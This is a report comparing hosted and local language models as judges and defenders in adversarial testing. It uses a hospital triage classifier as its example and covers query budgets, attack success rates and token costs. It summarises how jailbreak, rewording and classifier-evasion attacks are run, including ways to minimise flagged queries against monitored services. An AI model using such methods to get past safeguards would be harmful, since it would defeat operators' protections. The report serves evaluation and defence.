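# Large Hosted Models and Small Local Models as Judges and Defenders in Adversarial Evaluation: Cost and Privacy

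## Judges, defenders and the case for running them locally

Adversarial evaluation tests an AI system by searching for inputs that make it fail. The tester repeatedly alters an input and checks what the system does with it, until the system fails or the allowed number of tries runs out. Other language models now do much of the work around such a test. One may write the altered inputs, another may screen them before they reach the system, and another may decide whether the system failed. For these tasks, the tester usually chooses between a large commercial model, which a provider runs and bills for over the internet, and a small downloadable model that runs on the tester's own machines.

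A hospital might use a language model to sort incoming patient messages into urgent and routine. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) notes that such messages are informal, incomplete and written before any professional assessment. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It found colloquialisms in 59% of them, compared with 20% of scenarios written by physicians. Patients can describe the same complaint in many ways, and the hospital would want to know whether wording alone can make the model classify an urgent message as routine.

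Rewording a case can make a language model less accurate. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models and ten physicians on patient descriptions that a model had rewritten in a more colourful or more anxious tone, or with the patient's gender swapped or removed. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five on the original texts at 91.7%, lost about ten points when the tone turned colourful. On the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point on average, while two of the models lost 13 and 14 points. The study tried at most four rewordings of each case, all chosen beforehand, whereas an adversarial test keeps searching for the worst one.

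### One round of the test

Suppose a patient has written "tight chest since last night and my left arm is numb", and the classifier has correctly marked it urgent. A round of the hospital's test then runs like this:

1. The attacker, which may be a simple program or another language model, proposes a rewording: "chest a bit tight since last night, left arm's gone to sleep lol". Each such candidate is one attempt.
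2. The rewording passes through the defender, if the hospital has one. A defender is a model that sits before or after the system under test and blocks, flags or rewrites adversarial text.
3. What comes out of the defender goes to the target, the system whose resistance the hospital wants to measure. Here that is the triage classifier.
4. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded.
5. The attacker receives the result and proposes another rewording. The round repeats until an attempt succeeds or the hospital reaches its query budget, the largest number of attempts it allows for one message.

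The attacks here are adaptive, meaning that each attempt depends on how the defended system answered the last one. Each request to a model counts as a call, so a single attempt can take four or five: one to the attacker, one to the defender, one to the target and one or two to judges. Providers bill these calls by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) runs a loop very close to this one, without the defender, on models that answer questions from supplied documents. In one of its attacks, a language model rewords the question. One judge then scores the answer against five criteria for unfaithfulness to the documents, and a second judge compares the new question with the original. The attacker's reward is the first judge's score, minus a very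 large penalty if the second judge finds that the meaning has changed. This penalty steers the search back towards paraphrases that keep the original meaning.

In an earlier example of a language model as defender, *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) placed the model in front of a text classifier. They told it to leave natural sentences alone and repair tampered ones, changing as few characters as possible. They tested both a hosted model, GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service, and a local one, Llama-2-7b on their own graphics processors.

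Developers train guard models specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, and these models can serve as judges or defenders. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests three, from Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, with 8, 12 and 20 billion parameters (the numerical values learned in training). The general-purpose open models in the same comparison have from 3 to 235 billion.

### When a test needs a judge

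The hospital can check part of its result without a model. The classifier's output changed from "urgent" to "routine", and a line of code can detect that at no cost. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) scored attacks this way on five models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, counting an attack as successful when the label flipped.

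An example from Vitorino and colleagues shows the problem. Their attack changed a story's "ample opportunity" for action and suspense to "ample need" for action and "screenplay", and a director's "tremendous skill" to "most skill". The label flipped from positive to negative, so the attempt counted as a success, although the new sentence is half nonsense and a reader might well find it less positive too. The researchers concede that the replacements sometimes make the text less coherent. The same flaw would be worse in the hospital's case, because if a rewording drops the numb arm altogether, the classifier may answer "routine" and that answer could be correct.

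The hospital also has to check whether the rewording keeps the meaning, which comparing strings cannot settle. An arm that has "gone to sleep" is close to a numb arm, but a triage nurse may not treat them as the same thing. Getting the same advice from physicians for both versions doesn't settle it either. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not establish that a rewrite is clinically equivalent. In chatbot tests, the need to judge meaning arises earlier, because the target writes free text and the tester has to decide whether a response is harmful. A human or model judge can make these decisions.

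Sharma and colleagues count a new question as having the same meaning as the old one if each entails the other, and they use a language model to decide this. For attacks that generate thousands of candidates, they found it computationally intractable to run the model at every step, so during the search they used a numerical measure of sentence similarity that takes little compute, and they kept the strict judge for the final scoring. A judge can therefore run on every attempt and steer the attacker, or run only at the end, which takes far fewer calls.

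Two people then re-judged 150 of the examples using the same rubrics. Their agreement with the model judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.80 and 0.86 on unfaithful answers, and 0.68 and 0.64 on whether two sentences mean the same. Sameness of meaning seems to be harder to judge, at least on these data.

### Scoring the target and scoring the judge

The headline figure of an adversarial test is the attack success rate, the share of test examples for which at least one attempt counts as a success. Both Lin and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues leave out the examples that the target got wrong to begin with:

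attack success rate = (examples right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (examples right before the attack)

Sharma and colleagues count a flip in the numerator only if the equivalence judge also accepts the rewording. Suppose the hospital tests 100 messages, the classifier gets 90 right, and the attack flips 27 of those, for a success rate of 30%. If the judge rejects 9 of the 27 rewordings because they changed the meaning, and the search finds no replacements, the rate drops to 20%. The classifier's behavior is the same in both cases, so an error by the judge directly changes the classifier's score.

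Precision and recall also measure how good a judge is. For a judge in the loop, a positive verdict means that the attempt succeeded. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of successful attempts that it identifies.

The counts in Basu and colleagues provide a worked example, though the models there were doing triage, not judging attacks. Three physicians labelled the 2,000 messages and found 165 that described a hazard. Claude Opus 4.7, a large hosted model from Anthropic, flagged 286 messages, of which 49 were real hazards, giving it a precision of 17% (49/286) and a recall of 30% (49/165). A simple statistical classifier that the team had trained on similar messages flagged 1,825 messages and caught 160 of the hazards, for a precision of 9% and a recall of 97%.

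Precision also depends on how rare the real positives are. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 237 of the 1,835 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 13%. Because harmless messages outnumbered hazards eleven to one, these false alarms outnumbered the correct flags. For a judge in the loop, the false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. An attack can produce a great many failed attempts, so even a low rate can lead to many false successes.

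### Open-weight, small, local and private

Advice to "use a local model" as a judge or defender tends to conflate four properties. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters. It is small if it has few enough parameters to run on modest hardware. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) sets the limit at 14 billion and describes such models as running on a single graphics processor. A model is local if it runs on hardware that the evaluating organisation controls. Privacy is a property of the whole arrangement more than of the model, and it means that the test data reach only those who have permission to hold them.

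Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a large open-weight model. The weights are free to download from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time. The technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculates that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, which is too much for almost any single consumer machine. An organisation with racks of suitable processors could still run it in-house as a large local model.

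Most users will rent access to the model. The previous version, Kimi K3, is just as large. Microsoft's cloud customers can use it through Fireworks AI, which supplies the computing, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Under the terms in Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *FW-Kimi-K3*, customer data leaves Microsoft's systems for Fireworks. A hospital that chose the model for its open weights but used it this way would share its patients' messages with both companies.

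Small models aren't always local either. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes the model as the company's cheapest, fastest and most capable small one. Anthropic recommends it for high-volume classification and routing, which is close to what a judge does, but offers it only as a hosted service. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) evaluates four "small, cost-efficient" judges, all accessed over the internet. For hosted models like these, "small" mostly refers to the provider's price tier. Local models, in turn, aren't always open-weight. For example, a hospital may run a classifier that it trained itself and never published.

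Running a judge locally does not guarantee privacy, though privacy is the property people most often take for granted in a local model. If a hospital runs the judge on its own server but the target or the attacker is hosted, every attempt still sends the patient's words to the provider. Data can also stay private, in the sense of going only where it is allowed to go, without a local model. Basu and colleagues removed identifying details from their messages by a method set out in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and then ran the messages through hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The message text remains under a data-use agreement. Contracts with providers can also protect data. DeepInfra, which rents out Kimi K3, advertises zero data retention, meaning that it does not store prompts or outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. The degree of protection depends on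 the provider's terms.

### The argument for small local models

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, sets out the motives. Cloud judges raise concerns about privacy and running costs, some schemes make more remote calls than the task can justify, and a small organisation may hold expert knowledge that it does not want to hand to a provider. The survey presents small models as a way round these problems. Laddha and colleagues make much the same case and add that a provider can change its model without telling anyone. With an open-weight judge the tester can at least pin one version and keep it, as *aipsy-judge* (2026) points out. Leaving that last advantage aside, the argument comes down to four premises:

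1. A serious attack needs many calls per test example.
2. At that number of calls a large hosted model costs too much, and a small local one does not.
3. The small model is good enough for its role.
4. Some of the data may not go to a provider.

The first premise concerns query budgets, which range from a few attempts to thousands. For the second, Laddha and colleagues calculate the cost of a hosted judge as *N* × (*αB*<sub>in</sub> + *βB*), where *N* is the number of judgments, *B*<sub>in</sub> and *B* are the tokens the judge reads and writes per judgment, and *α* and *β* are the corresponding prices per token. The cost grows in proportion to *N*, which an adversarial search drives up. What counts as "good enough" in the third premise depends on the role. A judge needs adequate precision and recall, whereas a defender has to stop or repair hostile text and leave ordinary messages unchanged.

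The cost argument depends on premises 1 to 3 and applies to a test on public film reviews as much as to one on medical records. The privacy argument depends only on premises 3 and 4, because even one forbidden message is unacceptable, regardless of the number of calls or their price. Without premise 3, the cost argument would support only a cheap way to get a wrong attack success rate. The privacy argument would still rule out the provider, but the hospital would have to read the results by hand or find the hardware for a bigger model.

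Neither argument covers every option. Premise 4 favours models of any size that run on the organisation's own machines, so Kimi K3.1 Pro on a hospital's own racks would satisfy it. Premise 2 compares a large hosted model with a small local one but leaves out small hosted models. When the test data can be sent outside the organisation, a small hosted model may be the small local model's closest competitor.

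## How many model calls one attacked example takes

The case for small local models begins with the premise that a serious attack needs many calls per test example. Some attacks do and some don't. A fixed list of hostile prompts takes two or three calls per example. An attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the input takes roughly fifty to a hundred, and one that repeats the same request can run to tens of thousands. The same formula gives the count for all of them:

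calls per example = attempts × (target calls + attacker calls + defender calls + judge calls)

The terms in brackets are average calls per attempt, so they can be fractions. One request to an attacker model can return several rewordings, and a judge that runs only when the label flips averages far less than one call per attempt.

### Four attacks, counted

The table assumes a defender that takes one call per attempt and a run that uses its whole budget.

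| Attack | Attempts | Target | Attacker | Defender | Judge | Calls per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Iterative rewriting | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Word substitution on a classifier | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Repeated sampling | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |

With a fixed list, someone wrote the prompts beforehand, so the attacker makes no calls during the test.

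Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, allowed a well-known iterative rewriting attack twenty attempts. They ran it on three open models of about 7 billion parameters, with a 12-billion-parameter model as attacker and a 26-billion-parameter model as judge. For the same attack, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) allowed nine attempts, and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) allowed ten. Success rates published for the same attack can therefore come from very different amounts of searching.

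Some rewriting attacks also make more calls per attempt. In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) attack systems that check factual claims against evidence. They present ten queries to the target per claim as a small number, but each attempt also uses one model to rewrite the claim, another to revise the rewriter's instructions after a failure, and two model-based checks, on meaning and coherence. That makes five calls per attempt and up to about fifty per claim. Removing the model that revises the instructions cuts the calls by a fifth but lowers success against the search company Perplexity's fact checker from 20% to 15%. A query to the target can also take more than one call, because one of the targets is a pair of language-model agents that search the web.

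The word-substitution attack in the table takes its synonyms from a stored list, and a string comparison detects the flipped label, so only the target and the defender have to run on every attempt. The hospital from the earlier example would need one more call at the end to check that the successful text still means the same as the original, for a total of 201 calls. Running the meaning judge on every attempt would bring the total to 300.

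Repeated sampling sends the same request many times and relies on randomness in the target's answers. The target writes free text, so a judge has to read every answer. The 10,000 attempts in the table are an illustration, but Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version with 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, which took 5,000 target calls. With 10,000 attempts per request, the same 50 requests would take 500,000 target calls, or 1.5 million calls in total if a defender and a judge are each called once per attempt.

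### What a larger budget finds

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If one rewording in 200 misleads the hospital's classifier, the attack success rate would be 5% with ten attempts, 39% with a hundred and over 99% with a thousand. A tester who stopped at ten would report that the classifier resists the attack 95% of the time. A small budget makes a system look safer than it is because the test treats a failure to find a bad input as if none existed.

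Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect in Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Their judge counted none of the 50 unchanged requests as a success when they took one answer per request, and half when they took 100. Part of the rise may be judge error, since some answers were incoherent or unrelated, and each extra answer gives the judge another chance to be wrong.

The formula also assumes that every example is equally easy to attack. If the attack can't find a misleading rewording for half of the hospital's messages, its success rate levels off at 50%. Adaptive attacks violate the formula's assumption that attempts are independent, but they also succeed more often with more queries. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small hosted model, the attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) succeeded on 14% of requests with five queries and 31% with forty.

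Experiments on text classifiers come closer to the hospital's case. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a word-substitution attack that uses only the classifier's output label. The attack was run against BERT, an older and much smaller language model often used for classification. With a limit of 100 queries, it flipped the label on 27.8% of short film-review sentences. With a limit of 2,000 (1,000 according to another table in the paper), it flipped 42.5%. The gain was about twice as large on questions from Yahoo, which average 151 words, where success rose from 37.4% to 66.0%. Length probably explains some of the larger gain, because the attack uses about one query per word to find which words matter before it changes any.

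The number of queries also depends on how much of the target's output the attacker can see. On another set of film reviews, with no query limit, Zhu and colleagues flipped 47.6% of BERT's labels with an average of 821 queries per text. An older attack that used the classifier's confidence score flipped 46.5% with an average of only 51. A hospital that tests its own classifier can often see that score, so it may need far fewer queries than an outsider would.

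Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, attacked classifiers that detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news, with budgets of 10, 50, 100 or 250 queries per text. Their own attack, which uses a language model to rephrase the text, did best from 10 to 100 queries. At 250, a word-replacement attack designed for unlimited queries did better. Because the strongest attack depended on the budget, a tester who ran only one attack could have drawn the wrong conclusion at either a low or a high budget.

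In the main experiment, which allowed 50 queries per text, two word-replacement attacks flipped none of the long news articles, which average 709 words, on any of the four classifiers tested. One of the two begins by measuring how much each word matters, and on a long article this uses up all 50 queries before the attack has replaced anything. When the researchers made it choose words at random instead, it flipped between 11% and 28% of the articles, depending on the classifier. Its original 0% resulted from how it used its queries and is not evidence that the classifiers are robust.

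These budgets leave out the calls to the rephrasing model. Przybyła and colleagues split each text into fragments and send every fragment to that model, which returns five rephrasings at a time, so a news article may well take dozens of these calls. The calls can go to a small model. The researchers tried six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the smallest scored best on two of the four tasks.

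Vitorino and colleagues, whose film-review attacks appeared earlier, report how many queries three attacks needed on five language models:

| Attack | Average queries | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement from a short predefined list | about 2 | 10–40% |
| Free word replacement | 85–135 | 80–100% |
| Typing errors | 339–381 | 50–90% |

The averages seem to cover only successful attacks, and every success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each is based on very few reviews. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. Still, a limit of ten queries would have ruled out almost everything except the attack that used the fewest, and all five models would have looked fairly robust.

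Researchers usually defend a small budget as realistic. Przybyła and colleagues settled on 50 calls because social networks seem to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day, and Zhu and colleagues point to the rate limits of online model services. A small budget is reasonable for testing what one outsider with one account could do. As Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge, it does not cover an attacker who has a copy of the target, which anyone can get if the target's weights are open. It also does not suit the hospital, which mainly wants to know whether some ordinary wording would mislead its classifier, because patients will send many thousands of wordings whatever the limit per account.

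### When some queries cost more than others

A count of queries treats them all as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that this is wrong for systems that exist to catch bad content. If such a system flags a query, it may throttle or suspend the account that sent it, whereas a query that passes costs the attacker almost nothing. They write the attacker's cost as

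cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> × *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> × *c*<sub>flagged</sub>

where *Q*<sub>total</sub> is the number of all queries, *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> the number that the system flags, *c*<sub>0</sub> the small cost of any query and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> the much larger penalty for a flagged one.

In tests of five existing attacks on an image classifier, the classifier flagged at least half of each attack's queries. The most efficient attack needed 328 queries, 244 of which were flagged. If a flagged query costs the attacker a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, those 244 account for more than 99% of the total cost.

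Counting only flagged queries instead of all queries can also change which attack looks better. Debenedetti and colleagues built versions of the attacks that send extra harmless queries to avoid flagged ones. One version made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged ones. It is much worse by total queries, but could be the cheaper choice on a service that closes accounts quickly. The researchers estimate that this would require a flagged query to cost about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, balance the two kinds of query instead of minimising only the expensive kind, and report lower total costs across a range of penalties.

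Real attacks may also take more queries than laboratory studies report. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) attacked live cloud services and found the attacks less effective than earlier papers had reported. All three studies concern images, so their numbers may not carry over to text, but the reasoning about penalties applies to any service that monitors its users.

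Menon and Cheng apply a related idea to chatbots. They score later successes lower because each further call to a deployed system gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. A success scores 1 − 0.2 × (*K*/*N*)<sup>2</sup>, where *K* is the number of target calls after the first and *N* is the maximum. For the rewriting attack with 20 attempts, the adjustment lowered the success rates from 60%, 31% and 17% to 48%, 24.8% and 13.6%. Each adjusted rate is four-fifths of the original because every run was counted as using the maximum number of calls. For this attack, then, the adjustment adds no information to the plain success rate beyond the researchers' choice of 0.2 as the penalty.

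Such penalties matter to attackers but hardly affect evaluators. A hospital that tests a classifier on its own server doesn't risk suspension, though a provider might object to the same test on a hosted model.

### Counting operations instead of queries

Queries also differ in how much computing they take. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure attacks in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a processor carries out. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens. For an attack that draws on a fixed set of prompt templates, the cost of one attempt is

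2 × *N*<sub>target</sub> × *L*<sub>answer</sub> + 2 × *N*<sub>judge</sub> × *L*<sub>judge</sub>

where *L*<sub>answer</sub> is the length of the target's answer and *L*<sub>judge</sub> the length of the text that the judge reads. Iterative rewriting adds 2 × *N*<sub>attacker</sub> × *L*<sub>attacker</sub> for the model that writes the next prompt. A gradient attack, which needs access to the target's parameters, instead adds 131 × 2 × *N*<sub>target</sub> × *L*<sub>prompt</sub>. The 131 stands for 128 candidate prompts that the attack evaluates at each step, plus an allowance of 3 for computing the gradient.

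The researchers use these compute figures to draw a risk-compute curve. They run an attack with query budgets of up to ten and, for each budget, plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeded against the average number of operations spent per request. A request adds no more operations once the attack on it succeeds. If the curve rises steeply at low operation counts, the target takes little computing to break. The curve also shows how much computing the attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

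The results below are for three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 200 harmful requests. Each cell gives that summary figure in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate within ten queries.

| Target | Templates | Iterative rewriting | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
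| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | half never reached (36%) |

All three attacks had ten queries each, but against the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient attack took over 17 times as much computing as the templates to reach the halfway point, and it succeeded less often in the end. Query counts alone don't show this difference. The table is also evidence that serious attacks don't need many calls, at least against small open chatbots, since ten rewriting attempts were enough for nearly every request.

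The absolute totals need some caution because at least one doesn't fit the stated token counts. Ehghaghi and colleagues state that their judge, which has 8 billion parameters, reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per attempt. By their formula, a single judgment would take at least 2 × 8 billion × 1,800, or about 29 trillion operations. Yet in the table, the whole template attack on the smallest model takes 8.2 trillion, including the judge. Even with only one attempt, the judge could have read at most about 500 tokens. An input of roughly that size also fits the paper's description of the judge, which cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the answer to 1,500. The 1,800 to 2,200 may be a count of characters, at roughly four to a token, but this is a guess.

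The gradient attack shows a similar mismatch on another of the paper's targets, an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training. One full step should take at least 168 trillion operations, but the paper reports 59.3 trillion for reaching the halfway point. Comparisons within the table are probably more reliable than the totals.

If the judge reads 500 tokens and the target writes 250, one template attempt on the smallest model takes about 0.25 trillion operations for the target and 8 trillion for the judge, so the judge accounts for 97% of the computing. With the 7-billion-parameter target, which needs 3.5 trillion operations per answer, the judge's share is still about 70%.

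One of the main conclusions of Ehghaghi and colleagues is that model size offers little protection against attacks that need little computation. The success rates of 99% and 94% support this conclusion. They also find that the template attack takes only 2.8 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the smallest one, but this factor mostly reflects the judge, which stays the same size and accounts for most of the computation in both cases. On the assumptions above, the larger model takes about two attempts instead of one, and the computation spent on the target alone rises 28-fold, from about 0.25 trillion operations to 7 trillion.

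Operations are often hard to calculate for hosted models because the formula uses the number of parameters, which many providers do not publish. Users of these models have to work from tokens and prices instead.

### What the evaluator pays

An attacker may need fewer model calls than an evaluator running the same attack, because the attacker may need only one success and can move on to an easier target. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also read it to see whether it is useful, without calling a judge model. Attackers can also shift calls from the target to a model of their own. In Bethany and colleagues' comparison, the older attacks could query a stand-in model without limit but made only ten queries per claim to the real target. The calls to the stand-in did not count towards the query budget, but an evaluator who reproduces such an attack has to run them all.

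The evaluator also pays for every judgment and for every example on which the attack fails. If an attack stops at its first success, the number of attempts in the whole test is

(successes × average attempts per success) + (failures × query budget)

Suppose the hospital attacks the 90 messages that its classifier got right, with a limit of 100 attempts per message. The attack flips 27 of them after 30 attempts on average and fails on the other 63. The successes take 810 attempts and the failures take 6,300, so 89% of the 7,110 attempts are spent on messages that the attack never flips. Each attempt calls a target, a defender and a meaning judge, so the test takes 21,330 calls.

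The results of Przybyła and colleagues show the same imbalance. One version of their attack changed a BERT classifier's label on 30% of the long news articles, using an average of 38 queries per article with a limit of 50. If every failed attack used all 50 queries, the successful ones needed about 11 on average, and the failures accounted for 92% of all queries. More robust targets therefore take more queries to test, which tempts evaluators to lower the limit where a higher one would be most informative.

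Repeating an experiment further multiplies the number of calls. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each combination of model and attack on 200 requests, with up to ten attempts per request, and repeated this with ten random seeds to measure uncertainty. That allows up to 20,000 attempts per combination, each with a target call and a judge call. They ran everything locally. On one graphics processor, a single pass over the 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour for templates or rewriting, and three to ten hours for the gradient attack.

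Evaluators often use fewer examples when they work with hosted models. Bethany and colleagues used 500 of the 1,957 claims in their dataset, partly because of the cost of calls. Zhu and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts in their main experiments but only 100 for larger models, including ChatGPT, because of limits on calls. They report a success rate of 25% for ChatGPT. With 100 texts, that figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, compared with less than three for 1,000 texts.

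## What those calls cost on hosted and local models

At December 2026 prices, a million judge calls cost about $6,400 on a large hosted model and about $160 on a small hosted one. On a small local model, they cost roughly $50 to $400 in rented computing, plus the wages of whoever sets it up. These prices broadly support the second premise in the case for local models, that a large hosted model costs too much at this scale and a small local one does not. But almost all of the saving comes from using a small model rather than from running it locally.

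### The price of a hosted call

Providers charge one price for the tokens that a model reads and a higher one for the tokens that it writes. They give a discount on input that repeats from call to call, because they can keep the processed text in a cache. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers bill this as output. With prices in dollars per million tokens,

cost per call = [new input × input price + cached input × cache price + (answer + reasoning) × output price] ÷ 1,000,000

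OpenAI gives its customers essentially the same formula.

Suppose the hospital attacks 500 messages and allows 2,000 attempts on each, as a long word-substitution search might need. A judge compares every rewording with the original. Each call sends 1,500 tokens, with 1,000 for a rubric that explains what counts as the same meaning and 500 for the two messages and their context. The judge answers in 20 tokens. If no search stops early, the run makes a million judge calls, with 1.5 billion tokens of input and 20 million of output.

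Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a large hosted model, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 1,500 million input tokens cost $6,000 and the 20 million output tokens cost $400. The table gives the same calculation for other models, without caching or reasoning.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One million judge calls | Per message |
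|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 / $50 | $16,000 | $32.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 / $40 | $12,800 | $25.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 / $20 | $6,400 | $12.80 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4 / $20 | $6,400 | $12.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 / $10 | $3,200 | $6.40 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | $1.50 / $7.50 | $2,400 | $4.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | $0.25 / $1.50 | $405 | $0.81 |
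| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $160 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $160 | $0.32 |

These prices come from the providers: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and its Haiku page, OpenAI's price list, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* for the Gemini 4 models, and Google's developer price list for Flash-Lite. An older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is also in the cheapest group. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists it at $0.10 and $0.40, which would bring the run to $158.

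Opus 5.5 costs exactly 40 times as much as Haiku 5.5 for both input and output, so the length of the rubric or answer doesn't change the ratio. The price ratio between OpenAI's Astra and Luna is 100.

On Opus, the hospital's test costs $64 at 20 attempts per message, $320 at 100, $6,400 at 2,000, and $32,000 at 10,000. At 20 attempts, price is hardly a reason to avoid a large judge. Whether $6,400 is too much depends on how often the hospital runs the test. Repeating the 2,000-attempt test on five versions of the classifier, with three random seeds for each, would cost $96,000 on Opus and $2,400 on Haiku.

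The attacker and the defender also cost money if they are language models. Their inputs are shorter than the judge's, but their outputs are longer because each has to produce a whole message. If the attacker's input is 600 tokens, the defender's is 500, and each outputs 100, a million calls on Opus would cost $4,400 for the attacker and $4,000 for the defender. Including the judge, the total would be $14,800 on Opus and $370 on Haiku. The provider doesn't charge for the target, which is the hospital's own classifier.

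Regional processing and differences in how models divide text into tokens can also change any of these estimates, though by less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge 10% more for many of their current models when a customer wants processing kept in a particular region, which would raise the Opus judge bill to $7,040. According to Anthropic, the same text takes about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, while Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, measured about 25% more on one long prompt. If the hospital had counted its 1,500 and 20 tokens with the older model, the bill on Haiku 5.5 would be about $200. A small difference in price per token between two providers therefore may not show which one costs less until someone has run the same text through both.

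### What a cached rubric saves and what reasoning adds

The same rubric appears in all million calls and makes up 1 billion of the 1.5 billion input tokens. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read text from the cache, a twentieth of the normal input price. With caching, the rubric costs $200 instead of $4,000, and the whole run costs $2,600.

Storing the rubric costs little. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep text for five minutes, which comes to half a cent for this rubric on Opus. Even storing it again every five minutes for a week would add only about $10 to the hospital's bill. Google also charges an hourly storage fee for some models, but at its listed Flash-Lite rate of $1 per million tokens, storing the rubric would cost a tenth of a cent an hour.

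Caching works only on text at the start of the prompt that is identical from one call to the next. The hospital should therefore put the rubric first, then the original message, which stays the same for all 2,000 attempts on it, and the rewording last. If the original takes up 250 of the remaining 500 tokens, caching it as well lowers the cost of the Opus run to about $1,650.

Providers have usually set a minimum length for cached text, often 1,024 tokens or more, so a 1,000-token rubric might be slightly too short. The hospital could lengthen the rubric with worked examples. A 4,000-token rubric read from the cache would cost $800 on Opus, bringing the total to $3,200, still half the price of the short rubric without caching.

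Reasoning can cancel these savings. It is billed as output, which costs five times as much per token as input on most of the models in the table, so 300 reasoning tokens cost as much as the 1,500-token prompt and nearly double the bill.

| Model | No caching or reasoning | Cached rubric | 300 reasoning tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $16,000 | $7,000 | $31,000 | $22,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,800 | $5,000 | $24,800 | $17,000 |
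| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6,400 | $2,600 | $12,400 | $8,600 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $160 | $70 | $310 | $220 |

The costs in the columns without reasoning may be hard to achieve in practice. Anthropic marks reasoning as always on for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort settings from "low" to "max", none of which turns reasoning off. Anthropic's comparison doesn't mark reasoning as always on for Haiku, but Willison writes that users can't disable it for that model either. Haiku varies the amount of reasoning with the task, so a simple comparison of two messages may need little.

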